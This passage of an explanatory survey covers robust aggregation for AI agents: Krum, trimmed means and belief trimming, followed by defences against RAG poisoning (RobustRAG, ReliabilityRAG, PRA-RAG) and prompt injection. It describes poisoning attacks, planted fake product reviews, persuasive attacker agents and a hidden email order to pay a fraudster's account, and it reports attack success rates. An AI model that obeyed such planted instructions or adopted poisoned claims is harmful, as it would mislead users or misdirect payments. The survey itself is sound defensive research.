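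With f set to 2, Krum scores each quote by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. If £1 and one day count as equal distances, the quote of £10 and 5 days has a total of 3, the lowest of the seven. The table shows the price each method gives under the original attack and under a subtler one, in which the two hostile sellers quote £11.50. The delivery time is 5 days in every case.

| Method | Two hostile quotes of £45 | Two hostile quotes of £11.50 | Hostile quotes it provably tolerates, out of seven |
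|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | £20.00 | £10.43 | 0 |
| Median | £10.00 | £10.00 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | £10.33 | £10.33 | 2 |
| Geometric median | £10.58 | £10.58 | 3 |
| Krum | £10.00 | £11.00 | 2 |

An estimator's *breakdown point* is the share of hostile inputs beyond which an attacker can move the estimate without limit. It is zero for the mean, one half for the median and the geometric median, and, for the trimmed mean, the share dropped from each end. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of sources and f is the number that are hostile, so the hostile share it tolerates approaches one half as n grows. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes an adapted version of Krum that tolerates any hostile minority.

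Keeping the share of hostile sources below the breakdown point limits the damage but doesn't make the answer accurate. If three of seven sellers were hostile and all quoted high prices, the median would be the highest honest quote. Krum did well against the absurd quotes but worst of all against the plausible ones, because two quotes of £11.50 made the honest quote of £11 look like the middle of a cluster. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on distributed learning in which a few colluding participants exploited this weakness, defeating distance-based defences by staying within the normal spread of honest inputs.

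Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluders can defeat the simpler rule of returning the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This is why Krum ignores distant reports. In the example, one hostile seller could quote £70 and the other £20. The average of all seven quotes would then be exactly £20. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the quotes, so the rule would return £20. The geometric median minimises total distance rather than total squared distance, and it stays at £10.58.

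Krum also wastes information by returning only one report. MultiKrum averages several of the reports with the best scores, and practitioners often prefer it because it performs better. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

### The trouble with many dimensions

The distance between reports becomes a poor guide to which ones are hostile when each report contains many numbers. Suppose each contains 10,000, and honest sources typically miss each number by 0.1. These errors add up, so two honest reports are about 14 apart (0.1 × √20,000). A hostile report that gets 9,999 numbers exactly right and the last one wrong by 10 is also about 14 from each honest report. A rule based on overall distance can't identify it, even though one of its numbers is wrong by a hundred times the usual error.

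Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum reflects this problem. When each report contains d numbers, the proof requires the typical honest error in one number, multiplied by √d and by a factor that depends on n and f, to be smaller than the overall size of the true answer. Honest reports therefore have to become more accurate as d grows.

Returning a whole report is also unsafe when attackers can corrupt different entries in different reports. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves this for every rule that returns one of its inputs, including Krum. For example, seven directories might each list the same seven details about a supplier, with a different detail wrong in each directory. Returning any one directory would include an error, but taking the majority value for each detail would get all seven right.

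Combining each entry separately can produce an answer that makes no sense as a whole. Suppose three sources agree that a supplier keeps all 30 units of a part in one of three warehouses, but each names a different warehouse. Two of the three sources report zero units for each warehouse, so the median for every warehouse is zero, even though all three sources report 30 units in total. An agent can usually avoid this problem by deciding which detail its action depends on, such as an account number, and checking that detail by itself.

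### Beliefs that pass through a network

Agents may also need to combine beliefs instead of measurements. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, studied a network of agents that each make private observations and exchange beliefs with their neighbours. Up to f of the agents are Byzantine. The Byzantine agents know the whole system and can work together and send different messages to different neighbours.

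For each pair of hypotheses, an honest agent keeps a log likelihood ratio, which is positive if it favours the first hypothesis and negative if it favours the second. In each round it receives its neighbours' values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest with its own. It then adds the log likelihood ratio of all its own observations so far.

Suppose f is 1, an agent's current value is 0.5, and its neighbours send 2, 1.5, 1, −0.5 and 40. The agent drops 40 and −0.5, then averages the remaining three values with its own to get 1.25. Adding 0.7 from its own observations gives a new value of 1.95, or odds of about 7 to 1. Without trimming, the 40 would have raised those odds to more than 3,000 to 1.

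Su and Vaidya proved that every honest agent eventually learns the truth if the network stays well enough connected after losing the hostile agents and up to f of each honest agent's remaining incoming links. Whichever links are removed, exactly one group of agents must receive nothing from outside itself, and its members' combined observations must distinguish the truth from every alternative. Every learning rule based on this kind of consensus needs that condition.

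The rule finds the right hypothesis in the long run, but its output isn't a calibrated probability. Each round adds the agent's whole history again, so an observation from the first round has been counted ten times by the tenth. An agent that pays only when it is 95% sure shouldn't use the rule's output to decide.

In *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience*, Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019) have each agent keep a local belief that it updates only from its own observations. Its overall belief in a hypothesis is the lowest, rather than the average, of that local belief and its neighbours' beliefs, rescaled so that its beliefs across all hypotheses sum to 1. One agent with good evidence against a hypothesis can therefore rule it out for everyone. A liar could rule out the true hypothesis in the same way, so the Byzantine-resilient version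 discards extreme beliefs before taking the minimum.

### Experts who answer yes or no

Trimming also works for yes-or-no answers. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies how best to turn the answers of n experts into a probability when k of them are hostile. The hostile experts know the truth, see the other answers and can collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their mistakes may coincide in ways that the person combining the answers doesn't know about.

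Guo and Kong measured *regret*, here the expected error minus that of an ideal judge who sees only the honest answers and knows how they are related. They proved that, within limits, a trimmed mean has the smallest worst-case regret when error is the absolute difference between the probability and the truth. If k experts may be hostile, the rule drops k yeses and k noes and takes the share of yeses among the rest. With ten experts, two of them possibly hostile, seven yeses give a probability of 5/6 and eight give 1.

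The limits depend on how accurate the honest experts are. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 90% of the time, the proof holds until about 44% of the experts are hostile. If they are right only 60% of the time, it holds until about 17%. When the hostile share is large enough, which can still be a minority if the honest experts are weak, the best rule under this standard is to ignore all the experts and always give the same answer.

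This standard is very cautious, because it assumes the worst possible pattern of honest mistakes. The analysis also assumes that one honest yes makes the claim more likely than not. In the invoice example, a yes from a sender known to be honest raised the probability of a real change only from 2% to 28%, so the result doesn't apply there. The agent must also estimate k, and the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in that estimate.

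Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each about 85% accurate, and added hostile classifiers that always opposed the honest majority. A simple majority vote and a version of the trimmed rule that picks one of the remaining answers at random were both about 96% accurate. Following one classifier at random was much less accurate, especially when many were hostile. An agent with many fairly accurate sources may therefore gain little from a rule more complicated than a majority vote.

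### When most of the sources are hostile

If most sources are hostile, no method can reliably find the right answer from the reports alone, but it may still be possible to narrow down the options. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies *list-decodable learning*, in which a method returns a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. If a share α of the data is honest, the list needs roughly 1/α candidates.

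Suppose an agent has thirty price quotes. Ten are honest and near £10. An attacker supplied the rest, ten near £14 and ten near £45, and gave each group the same spread as the honest one. The quotes alone don't show which group is honest, but the agent can list £10, £14 and £45 as candidates. If a distributor it has already verified then quotes £10.40, the agent can choose £10.

Charikar and colleagues call the combination of a little trusted data with a lot of untrusted data *semi-verified learning*. A small amount of trusted data can be enough because it only has to distinguish between a few candidates. The untrusted data make the estimate more precise. If the distributor's price is as noisy as one honest quote, the average of the ten honest quotes is about three times as accurate. An attacker could place a false group at £10.50, and one trusted price might not distinguish it from the honest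 group. But choosing the false group would cause an error of only 50p.

The invoice example has only two candidates, the old account number and the new one. Even if one fraudster wrote most of the pages the agent found, a call to the supplier on the phone number already on file can settle which is correct. The approach takes much more work when α, the fraction of honest sources, is tiny, as it can be when one attacker poses as many sources. If 1 source in 1,000 is honest, there may be about a thousand candidates to choose from.

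### Groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents often exchange written answers, which have no obvious median the way prices do. Xu and colleagues tried to filter out hostile answers by converting each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring the angle between embeddings. Their filter accepted answers whose embeddings were within 0.65 radians of a central one.

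Filtering out answers far from the centre didn't work because honest answers varied too much. One in ten honest answers lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while attacks that kept the majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. About 90% of the attacks designed to evade the filter got through. A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers about twenty-fold without moving the attacks, so the attacks stood out. An agent comparing sources should therefore ask each one for a specific value, such as an account number, and keep the explanation separate.

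Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own voting protocol. In one case, eight honest agents split 5–3 in favour of "insufficient evidence" for a claim. Two hostile agents voted for "support", making it 5–5. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the system certified a verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected. Requiring the winner to lead by at least one vote fixed this, though the system then reached slightly fewer decisions.

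### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted trimming to written answers. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent allows for up to F unreliable neighbours and follows these steps:

1. It answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and rates the answers they send back, taking no account of how confident the senders claim to be.
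3. Among the answers it rates below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It writes a new answer after reading those that remain, along with its ratings of them. It may keep its old answer.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. Each agent needs more than F neighbours, or the filter could remove every answer the agent receives. The network must also stay connected after the agents drop answers.

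Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, which relies on each agent's self-reported confidence. Most tests used four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker that gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The test on HMMT, a mathematics competition, used four strong agents and three attackers. The table shows average accuracy before and after six rounds on a complete network, in which every agent can message every other.

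| Questions | Strong model | SAC | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.5% → 69.5% | 69.0% → 14.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 55.7% → 62.1% | 56.6% → 45.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.4% → 58.6% | 61.9% → 0.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 53.3% | 57.1% → 5.7% |

The averages include the attackers, so they understate how well the honest agents did. In the HMMT test, all four honest agents started with every answer correct. After six rounds, their accuracy was 93% with SAC and 10% with CP-WBFT.

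These results are strong evidence against trusting self-reported confidence, since a liar can always claim to be certain. They are weaker evidence of how SAC would perform against a capable attacker, because the attackers only replayed a weaker model's answers. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may rate correct answers below its own and drop them. SAC also requires many model calls, 91 per question with seven agents and six rounds.

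A model can often check a mathematical answer by working through it, but it can't work out a supplier's account number, so its ratings in that case would mostly reflect what it already believed. SAC would then have the same weakness as any method that trusts sources that agree with it.

In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a more persuasive attacker joined three honest agents debating exam questions and reduced their accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Among the defences tested, accuracy under attack was 32.3% with CP-WBFT, 36.8% with SAC and 46.1% with W-MSR, which is based on trimming extreme values. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack brought accuracy back to 68.8%. Ju and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to any of these defences, so an attacker who did might do more damage.

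### Can language-model agents agree at all?

Groups of language models can fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of these numbers within 50 rounds. Without any hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

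Warning the agents about possible attackers lowered their success rate even when there were none. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1% with the warning and 75.4% without it. Adding one to four real attackers to a group of eight honest agents reduced agreement further. The attackers rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number, but they usually kept it from finishing. They did this even though the rules made them send everyone the same message, so they couldn't use the traitorous general's main tactic of sending different messages to different recipients.

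Berdoz and colleagues tested only one hostile strategy, and both models are small by late-2026 standards, so stronger models might do better. But Xu and colleagues cite another study in which language-model agents failed to converge where the classical theory guarantees convergence. That theory assumes that participants follow the algorithm exactly, which language models may not do. With no attackers, a short program that made every agent adopt the lowest number proposed would have produced agreement after one exchange. When the sources' answers are numbers or choices from a fixed list, it is safer to have the models extract them and let ordinary software combine them.

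## Answering from retrieved documents that may be poisoned

A retrieval-augmented generation system combines sources every time it answers a question. Its *retriever*, which may be a web search engine or a similarity search over a private database, fetches perhaps ten passages. In the basic design, the language model reads all ten together, so nothing limits how far a single passage can change the answer.

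### Being fetched and being believed

A planted document works only if the retriever fetches it and the model then believes it. If the retriever fetches it 80% of the time and the model believes it in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds 48% of the time. A defence that halves either rate would reduce this to 24%.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an early attack that added five texts per target question to a database of millions and made the system give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The size of the database offered little protection, because a retriever returns the texts that most closely match a question, and an attacker can write texts to match the target question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes effective attacks that plant only one text per question.

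The same thing has happened on the open web. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices.

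Search engines have fought manipulated rankings for more than two decades, so getting a hostile passage retrieved isn't always easy. Still, most defences are designed on the assumption that some will get through, and are meant to limit how much those passages can change the answer.

### How many hostile passages a vote can survive

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This way, a hostile passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

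For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the system fetches k passages and an attacker gets k′ hostile ones among them, which leaves room for k − k′ honest ones. Let a be the number of honest votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. The attacker does best by giving all k′ hostile votes to the runner-up, which brings it to b + k′. The leading answer is therefore certain to win if

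a − b > k′

whatever the hostile passages contain and wherever they rank. With ten passages, the margins are:

| Hostile passages | Honest passages | Lead needed | Honest vote that survives | Honest vote that may not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5–3 | 5–4 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 5–2 | 5–3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5–1 | 5–2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5–0 | 5–1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | none | 5–0 |

In each surviving vote, one honest passage gives no answer, but in practice many more give none. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that, in three sets of test questions, only 19–31% of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer word for word. If three honest passages out of ten give the correct answer and the other honest passages give none, the correct answer wins against two hostile passages but not three.

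Voting is even less reliable when honest sources disagree. If seven honest reviews each recommend a different fitness tracker and three planted ones recommend the same fake, the fake wins with three votes to one for each of the others. Voting therefore protects against poisoning much better for questions with a single right answer than for recommendations.

An agent can make a similar calculation from the votes it has already collected. If up to k′ of the passages may be hostile, it subtracts k′ votes from the leading answer and checks whether that answer still leads. In the invoice example, the new account number leads six to one, so it would stay ahead if up to four of the pages were hostile, but this check doesn't help if one fraudster wrote all six.

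### Certifying written answers

Counting votes is harder when the model writes its answers freely, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two answers, and one passage is hostile. Keywords in two honest answers are always kept and those in none are always dropped, so the attacker controls only the keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer, by choosing whether to repeat them. To certify a question, the researchers try every combination of those keywords and check whether the worst resulting answer is still correct.

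The other version combines the passages as the model writes. For each candidate next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives after reading each passage separately. One passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, so a word that leads by more than k′ is safe, as in the vote. For longer texts, when the lead is small, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages.

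Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of three sets and on 50 requests for biographies, with one hostile passage in ten. The table gives the range of results across two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the versions of RobustRAG.

| Task | Accuracy or score without an attack | Certified accuracy or score |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
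| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 62.2–71.2 | 38.8–51.2 |

A certified accuracy of 71% means that for 71 of the 100 questions, no single hostile passage could have made the answer wrong, even if its author knew everything about the defence. The lowest biography score is an estimate from a sample of possible outputs.

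The certified figures are lower limits, and real attacks may do less damage. With RobustRAG's keyword method, Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 38% on short RealtimeQA answers, but it was 72% accurate against both attacks the researchers tried. Without the defence, it was 5% accurate against one and 16% against the other. RobustRAG's accuracy against the most damaging single passage possible is therefore between 38% and 72%.

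Calculating a certificate requires honest passages and the correct answer, so it measures how good a method is, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular answer. The vote margin doesn't depend on which model is answering, but both models are old, and a better one would probably get more answers right from each passage, raising the certified figures.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

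ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses the answers only to decide which passages to keep:

1. The model answers the question from each passage, and the system drops any passage that yields "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages without a contradiction. If several sets are equally large, it favours higher-ranked passages.
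4. The main model reads the passages in that set together and writes the final answer.

For example, if the first and fourth search results give the supplier's old account number and the second and third give the new one, the two sets are tied at two pages each. The system keeps the first and fourth because that set includes the top result.

If the smaller model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are hostile, this method keeps exactly the honest ones. The honest passages all agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the passages. A hostile passage contradicts every honest one, so any consistent set that includes it contains only hostile passages and must be smaller.

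Shen and colleagues also proved that, even with an imperfect contradiction detector, the chance of keeping a hostile passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most one passage in five is hostile and the detector's error rates are low enough. With twenty passages, four of them hostile, a detector could meet the conditions by wrongly flagging fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs and missing fewer than about 25% of real contradictions with hostile passages. The theorem gives no figure for ten passages. In simulations with ten passages, 5% false alarms, and 20% or 40% misses, hostile passages almost never got through until about three of the ten were hostile.

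The proof assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. This assumption fits accidental errors better than attacks, because wording that fools the detector when it compares a hostile passage with one honest passage will probably fool it with the others too. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that made the model give both the correct answer and a false one. The detector rarely marked this combined answer as contradicting the correct answer on its own. When the hostile passage was the top result of fifty, it reached the final set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack.

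Accuracy didn't fall, because a passage that allows both answers gives the model less reason to choose the false one. But such a passage might be enough for a fraudster. A page claiming that the supplier accepts payments to either account contradicts no other source, and an agent that believed it might still pay the wrong account.

Another weakness, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a passage could look harmless when the model reads it alone but mislead the model when read with others. The keyword version of RobustRAG is safer in this respect because its final step doesn't use the passages.

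Finding the largest consistent set among fifty passages can take too long, so ReliabilityRAG draws twenty random pairs, favouring higher-ranked passages, and has the model answer from each pair. It treats each pair as a single passage when it looks for contradictions. If hostile passages have 10% of the total weight, 81% of pairs should be free of them, and the chance that fewer than half of the twenty pairs are free of them is at most 2.1%.

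A hostile top result has about 10% of the weight, yet in the test it reached the final set for most questions. This is probably because many honest passages don't answer the question, and removing them increases the remaining passages' share of the weight. If removal left only a quarter of the other passages' weight, the hostile one would have about 31% of the total, and only 48% of pairs would exclude it.

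The method did better with ten passages. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini performed without an attack and when the top result was a false passage containing no instructions. The RobustRAG figures are for the keyword version.

| Task | Undefended | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 77% → 45% | 71% → 67% | 76% → 70% |
| Natural Questions | 66.6% → 58.6% | 60.4% → 58.0% | 66.0% → 64.2% |
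| Biographies, score out of 100 | 81.0 → 75.2 | 61.2 → 60.9 | 80.1 → 79.3 |

RobustRAG's scores fell the least under attack on RealtimeQA and biographies, but they started lower on all three tasks. On Natural Questions and biographies, it scored lower under attack than the undefended system. When the false passage was the last of the ten instead of the first, ReliabilityRAG's scores barely fell on any task.

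### Sampling combinations of passages

With eight passages, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms all 56 combinations of three and converts each into an embedding. It then finds the combination at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of these embeddings, and averages the three passages in that combination into one embedding. The model reads this embedding in place of the original text, rather than answering separately from each passage.

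The guarantee requires more than half of the three-passage combinations to be free of hostile passages. Eight passages give 56 combinations. One hostile passage leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers at most one hostile passage. With twelve passages it covers two, because 120 of the 220 combinations are then clean.

Under that condition, Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the chosen embedding, but they don't prove that the answer stays the same. In their tests, the limit under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians. Two embeddings at right angles are 1.57 radians apart, so these limits allow a large change in meaning. To show that the chosen combination is clean, they also have to assume that combinations with a hostile passage lie clearly apart from the others, but an attacker can try to write passages that blend in.

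The test results are more encouraging than the guarantee. On Natural Questions, with one planted passage in eight, the method reduced the attack success rate for Mistral-7B from 46% to 1% and raised its accuracy from 26% to 62%. With GPT-5-mini, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 9% across four attacks and three sets of questions. Tan and colleagues used published attacks at default settings, so an attacker who adapts to the method might do better.

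The same caution applies to defences that try to detect planted passages. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) look for signs of poisoning in the internal activity of a model that ranks passages, then replace the suspicious ones. This reduced attack success by about 89% on average, but it isn't guaranteed to work against an attacker who learns to evade the detector.

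### Cost, and questions that need several passages

Answering from each passage separately takes more calls to the language model, although each call is shorter:

| Method | Calls to the main model | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, ten passages, keywords | 11 | 1.9 to 3.7 times the undefended time |
| ReliabilityRAG, ten passages | 11, plus up to 45 comparisons by a smaller model | 0.61 seconds, against 0.17 undefended |
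| ReliabilityRAG, fifty passages | 21, plus up to 190 comparisons | 1.32 seconds, against 0.25 undefended |
| PRA-RAG, eight passages | 1, after comparing 56 combinations | about 6 seconds |

All of these times are for Mistral-7B, but the researchers used different software and prompts, so the absolute times aren't comparable between papers. Tan and colleagues, for example, measured RobustRAG at 26 to 27 seconds on their own system. With sixteen passages, PRA-RAG took over a minute when it compared all combinations and about 12 seconds when it sampled 200 of them.

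A bigger drawback is that both methods can fail when a question needs facts from more than one passage. Suppose the agent asks which bank the supplier's parent company uses. One page names the parent company and another names that company's bank. Neither page answers the question alone, so the model replies "I don't know" for each. RobustRAG then has nothing to count, and ReliabilityRAG drops both pages before it looks for contradictions.

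RobustRAG can instead read passages in groups. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups, and the two pages the agent needs may fall in the same one. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, grouping recovered the seven percentage points of accuracy lost by reading passages separately. But one hostile passage then corrupts one answer in four instead of one in ten, and certified accuracy fell.

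Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and holding a vote on each. The agent would first identify the parent company, then search for its bank. Each step needs its own search and set of calls, and an attacker who wins either vote can change the final answer.

The loss in accuracy varies between models. Tan and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions designed to need several documents. Without an attack or a defence, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B were both 55% accurate. RobustRAG lowered Vicuna-7B's accuracy to 44% but raised Mistral-7B's slightly, to 57%. PRA-RAG lowered Vicuna-7B's to 50% and Mistral-7B's to 49%. With a planted passage, Vicuna-7B was 31% accurate with RobustRAG and 49% with PRA-RAG, while Mistral-7B was 56% accurate with RobustRAG and 37% with PRA-RAG. A developer would therefore have to test both methods on their own model and questions.

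### Fact-checking what the agent fetched

A vote can't help when the planted document is the only one on its subject. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents work like human fact-checkers. An agent would choose which claims are worth checking, search for other evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain that decision to the user.

The experiment with 19 models and 60 misleading documents, ten in each of six areas, also tested whether this could work. In some runs, the model received a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that models still passed on to the user.

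| Help given to the model | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Fact-check | 39.0% | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 15.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 0% | 31.7% |

Undefended models did worst on fake charities, relaying 99.5% of those documents, and best on finance, where they relayed 71.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health documents but relayed all ten from fake charities. Larger models were not consistently safer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 relayed 78.3% of the documents, while the 405-billion-parameter version relayed 95%.

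These results show what models do when given correct warnings, because Schlichtkrull wrote a refutation and a source warning for every scenario. A real agent has to find that evidence itself, and Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems correctly verified only 60–65% of real-world claims. If a system refuted 62% of the misleading documents and found nothing on the rest, the average model would pass on about 58% of them instead of 39%.

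A model could also have scored perfectly by rejecting every document that came with a warning, since none of the documents was honest. An attacker could exploit such a model by publishing false warnings about honest pages. The attacker could also plant evidence where the fact-checker will look.

Databases of earlier fact-checks are a useful shortcut because false claims often recur. They are unlikely to cover one supplier's bank details.

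### Research agents that choose their own searches

Deep research agents run many searches over a long task and write a report from what they find. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several of these agents 100 research tasks and added misleading documents to what they could find. No report endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did on average when there was one. The systems included Gemini Deep Research and two open-source frameworks, each run on three models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

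The agents made little use of search rank. The open-source systems adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the misleading material was at the front of the search results and 64.5% when it was at the back. ReliabilityRAG favors higher-ranked pages, so it uses information that these agents mostly ignored. Adding more misleading documents didn't consistently make the problem worse, so an attacker may need only one.

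Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three behind the open-source systems, classified as misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. Those three models still adopted the documents' conclusions while doing research. As with GPT-5.5 and the medical papers that shared a clinical trial, being able to spot a problem didn't ensure that a model would use that ability.

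Zhu and colleagues told the agents to treat everything they found as unverified until other evidence supported it. They also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, searching the same poisoned pool as the first. Each defence reduced the number of false conclusions, but even the two together didn't eliminate them.

Bi and colleagues tested ten search agents on 120 shopping questions, with pages promoting invented brands among 72,039 real ones. They presented the same false claim as a bare assertion, as part of an ordinary-looking guide or review, or with apparent support from ratings, certificates and customer feedback. The agents were worse at recognising planted evidence when it appeared better supported. Agents that ran their own searches resisted the fake brands better than those that received a fixed set of pages. Telling agents to be cautious made them check more,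 but those that had already accepted a fake brand rarely dropped it after checking.

Guarantees based on counting hostile passages are also weaker when an agent chooses its own searches. *FORGE* (2026) explains that what a research agent reads early changes what it searches for next. One hostile page can therefore lead the agent to searches for which the attacker has planted many more. To rely on a vote margin, an agent should write its search query before it reads any untrusted results and count only the votes from that search.

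*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that websites can recognise requests from deep research agents and show poisoned text only to them. Someone who follows the citations in an agent's report would then find a harmless page. An agent should save the version of each page it read, so that a person or another program can check the evidence it used.

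## Keeping instructions in untrusted text from taking control

Voting and fact-checking limit what a hostile page can make an agent believe, but only if the agent evaluates the page before acting on it. Instructions planted in the page can make the agent act without evaluating it first.

### Why discounting isn't enough

Suppose the email about the supplier's bank details contains hidden text that orders any AI agent to pay the new account at once. Let b be the chance that the evidence convinces the agent that the change is real, and s the chance that the model follows the hidden order whatever it believes. The chance that the agent pays the new account is then

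s + (1 − s)b

Discounting the email reduces b, possibly to zero if the agent gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent still pays with probability s, because the model has to read the email to discount it. If s is 1% and the invoice is for £50,000, each such email costs £500 on average. No likelihood ratio describes this harm, because the agent may keep its estimate of the probability of a real change at 2% throughout.

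An order to make a payment could be treated as evidence that someone with authority wants it made. An ideal Bayesian agent would compare how likely the text is if its user wants the payment with how likely it is if the user doesn't, get a ratio close to 1, and carry on. A language model should do the same, but a sentence can affect its output even if the model hasn't worked out who wrote it.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection: text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, as Rijo explains, so developers have tried to train models to tell instructions from data, or to build the separation outside the model.

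### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over any in third-party text. The model learned to follow lower-priority instructions that were compatible with higher-priority ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. In training, the researchers treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool's output as conflicting.

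Rijo calls this ranking "a preference, not a partition". The model still reads the hostile text, and training only makes it less likely to obey it. In the formula, ranking lowers s but can't guarantee that s is zero.

Under the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the business that deploys it and users. It should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs only as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't obey them, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding what to do. If another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself.

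OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a formal order of authority. OpenAI's own rules rank above the developer's, which rank above the user's, while tool outputs, attachments and quoted text have no authority by default. The developer or user can delegate authority to them, for example by telling the agent to follow the steps in a file. An October 2025 revision added that a tool output can sometimes have implied authority, if following it fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement, but under both documents the agent should treat the invoice email's order as a fact about the email.

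Instructions in untrusted text are harder to handle when a user has delegated a decision to that text. If a manager tells the agent to follow the payment instructions in a supplier's email, and a fraudster wrote the email, the fraudster's instructions have the manager's authority behind them. The agent then has to weigh evidence again to judge whether the email is trustworthy.

### How often injections succeed in late 2026

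Developers estimate s by measuring an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within fifteen. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within fifteen attempts, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

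An attack success rate of 0.1% may still be too high for an agent that reads email. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At that rate, the email would take control of one agent on average.

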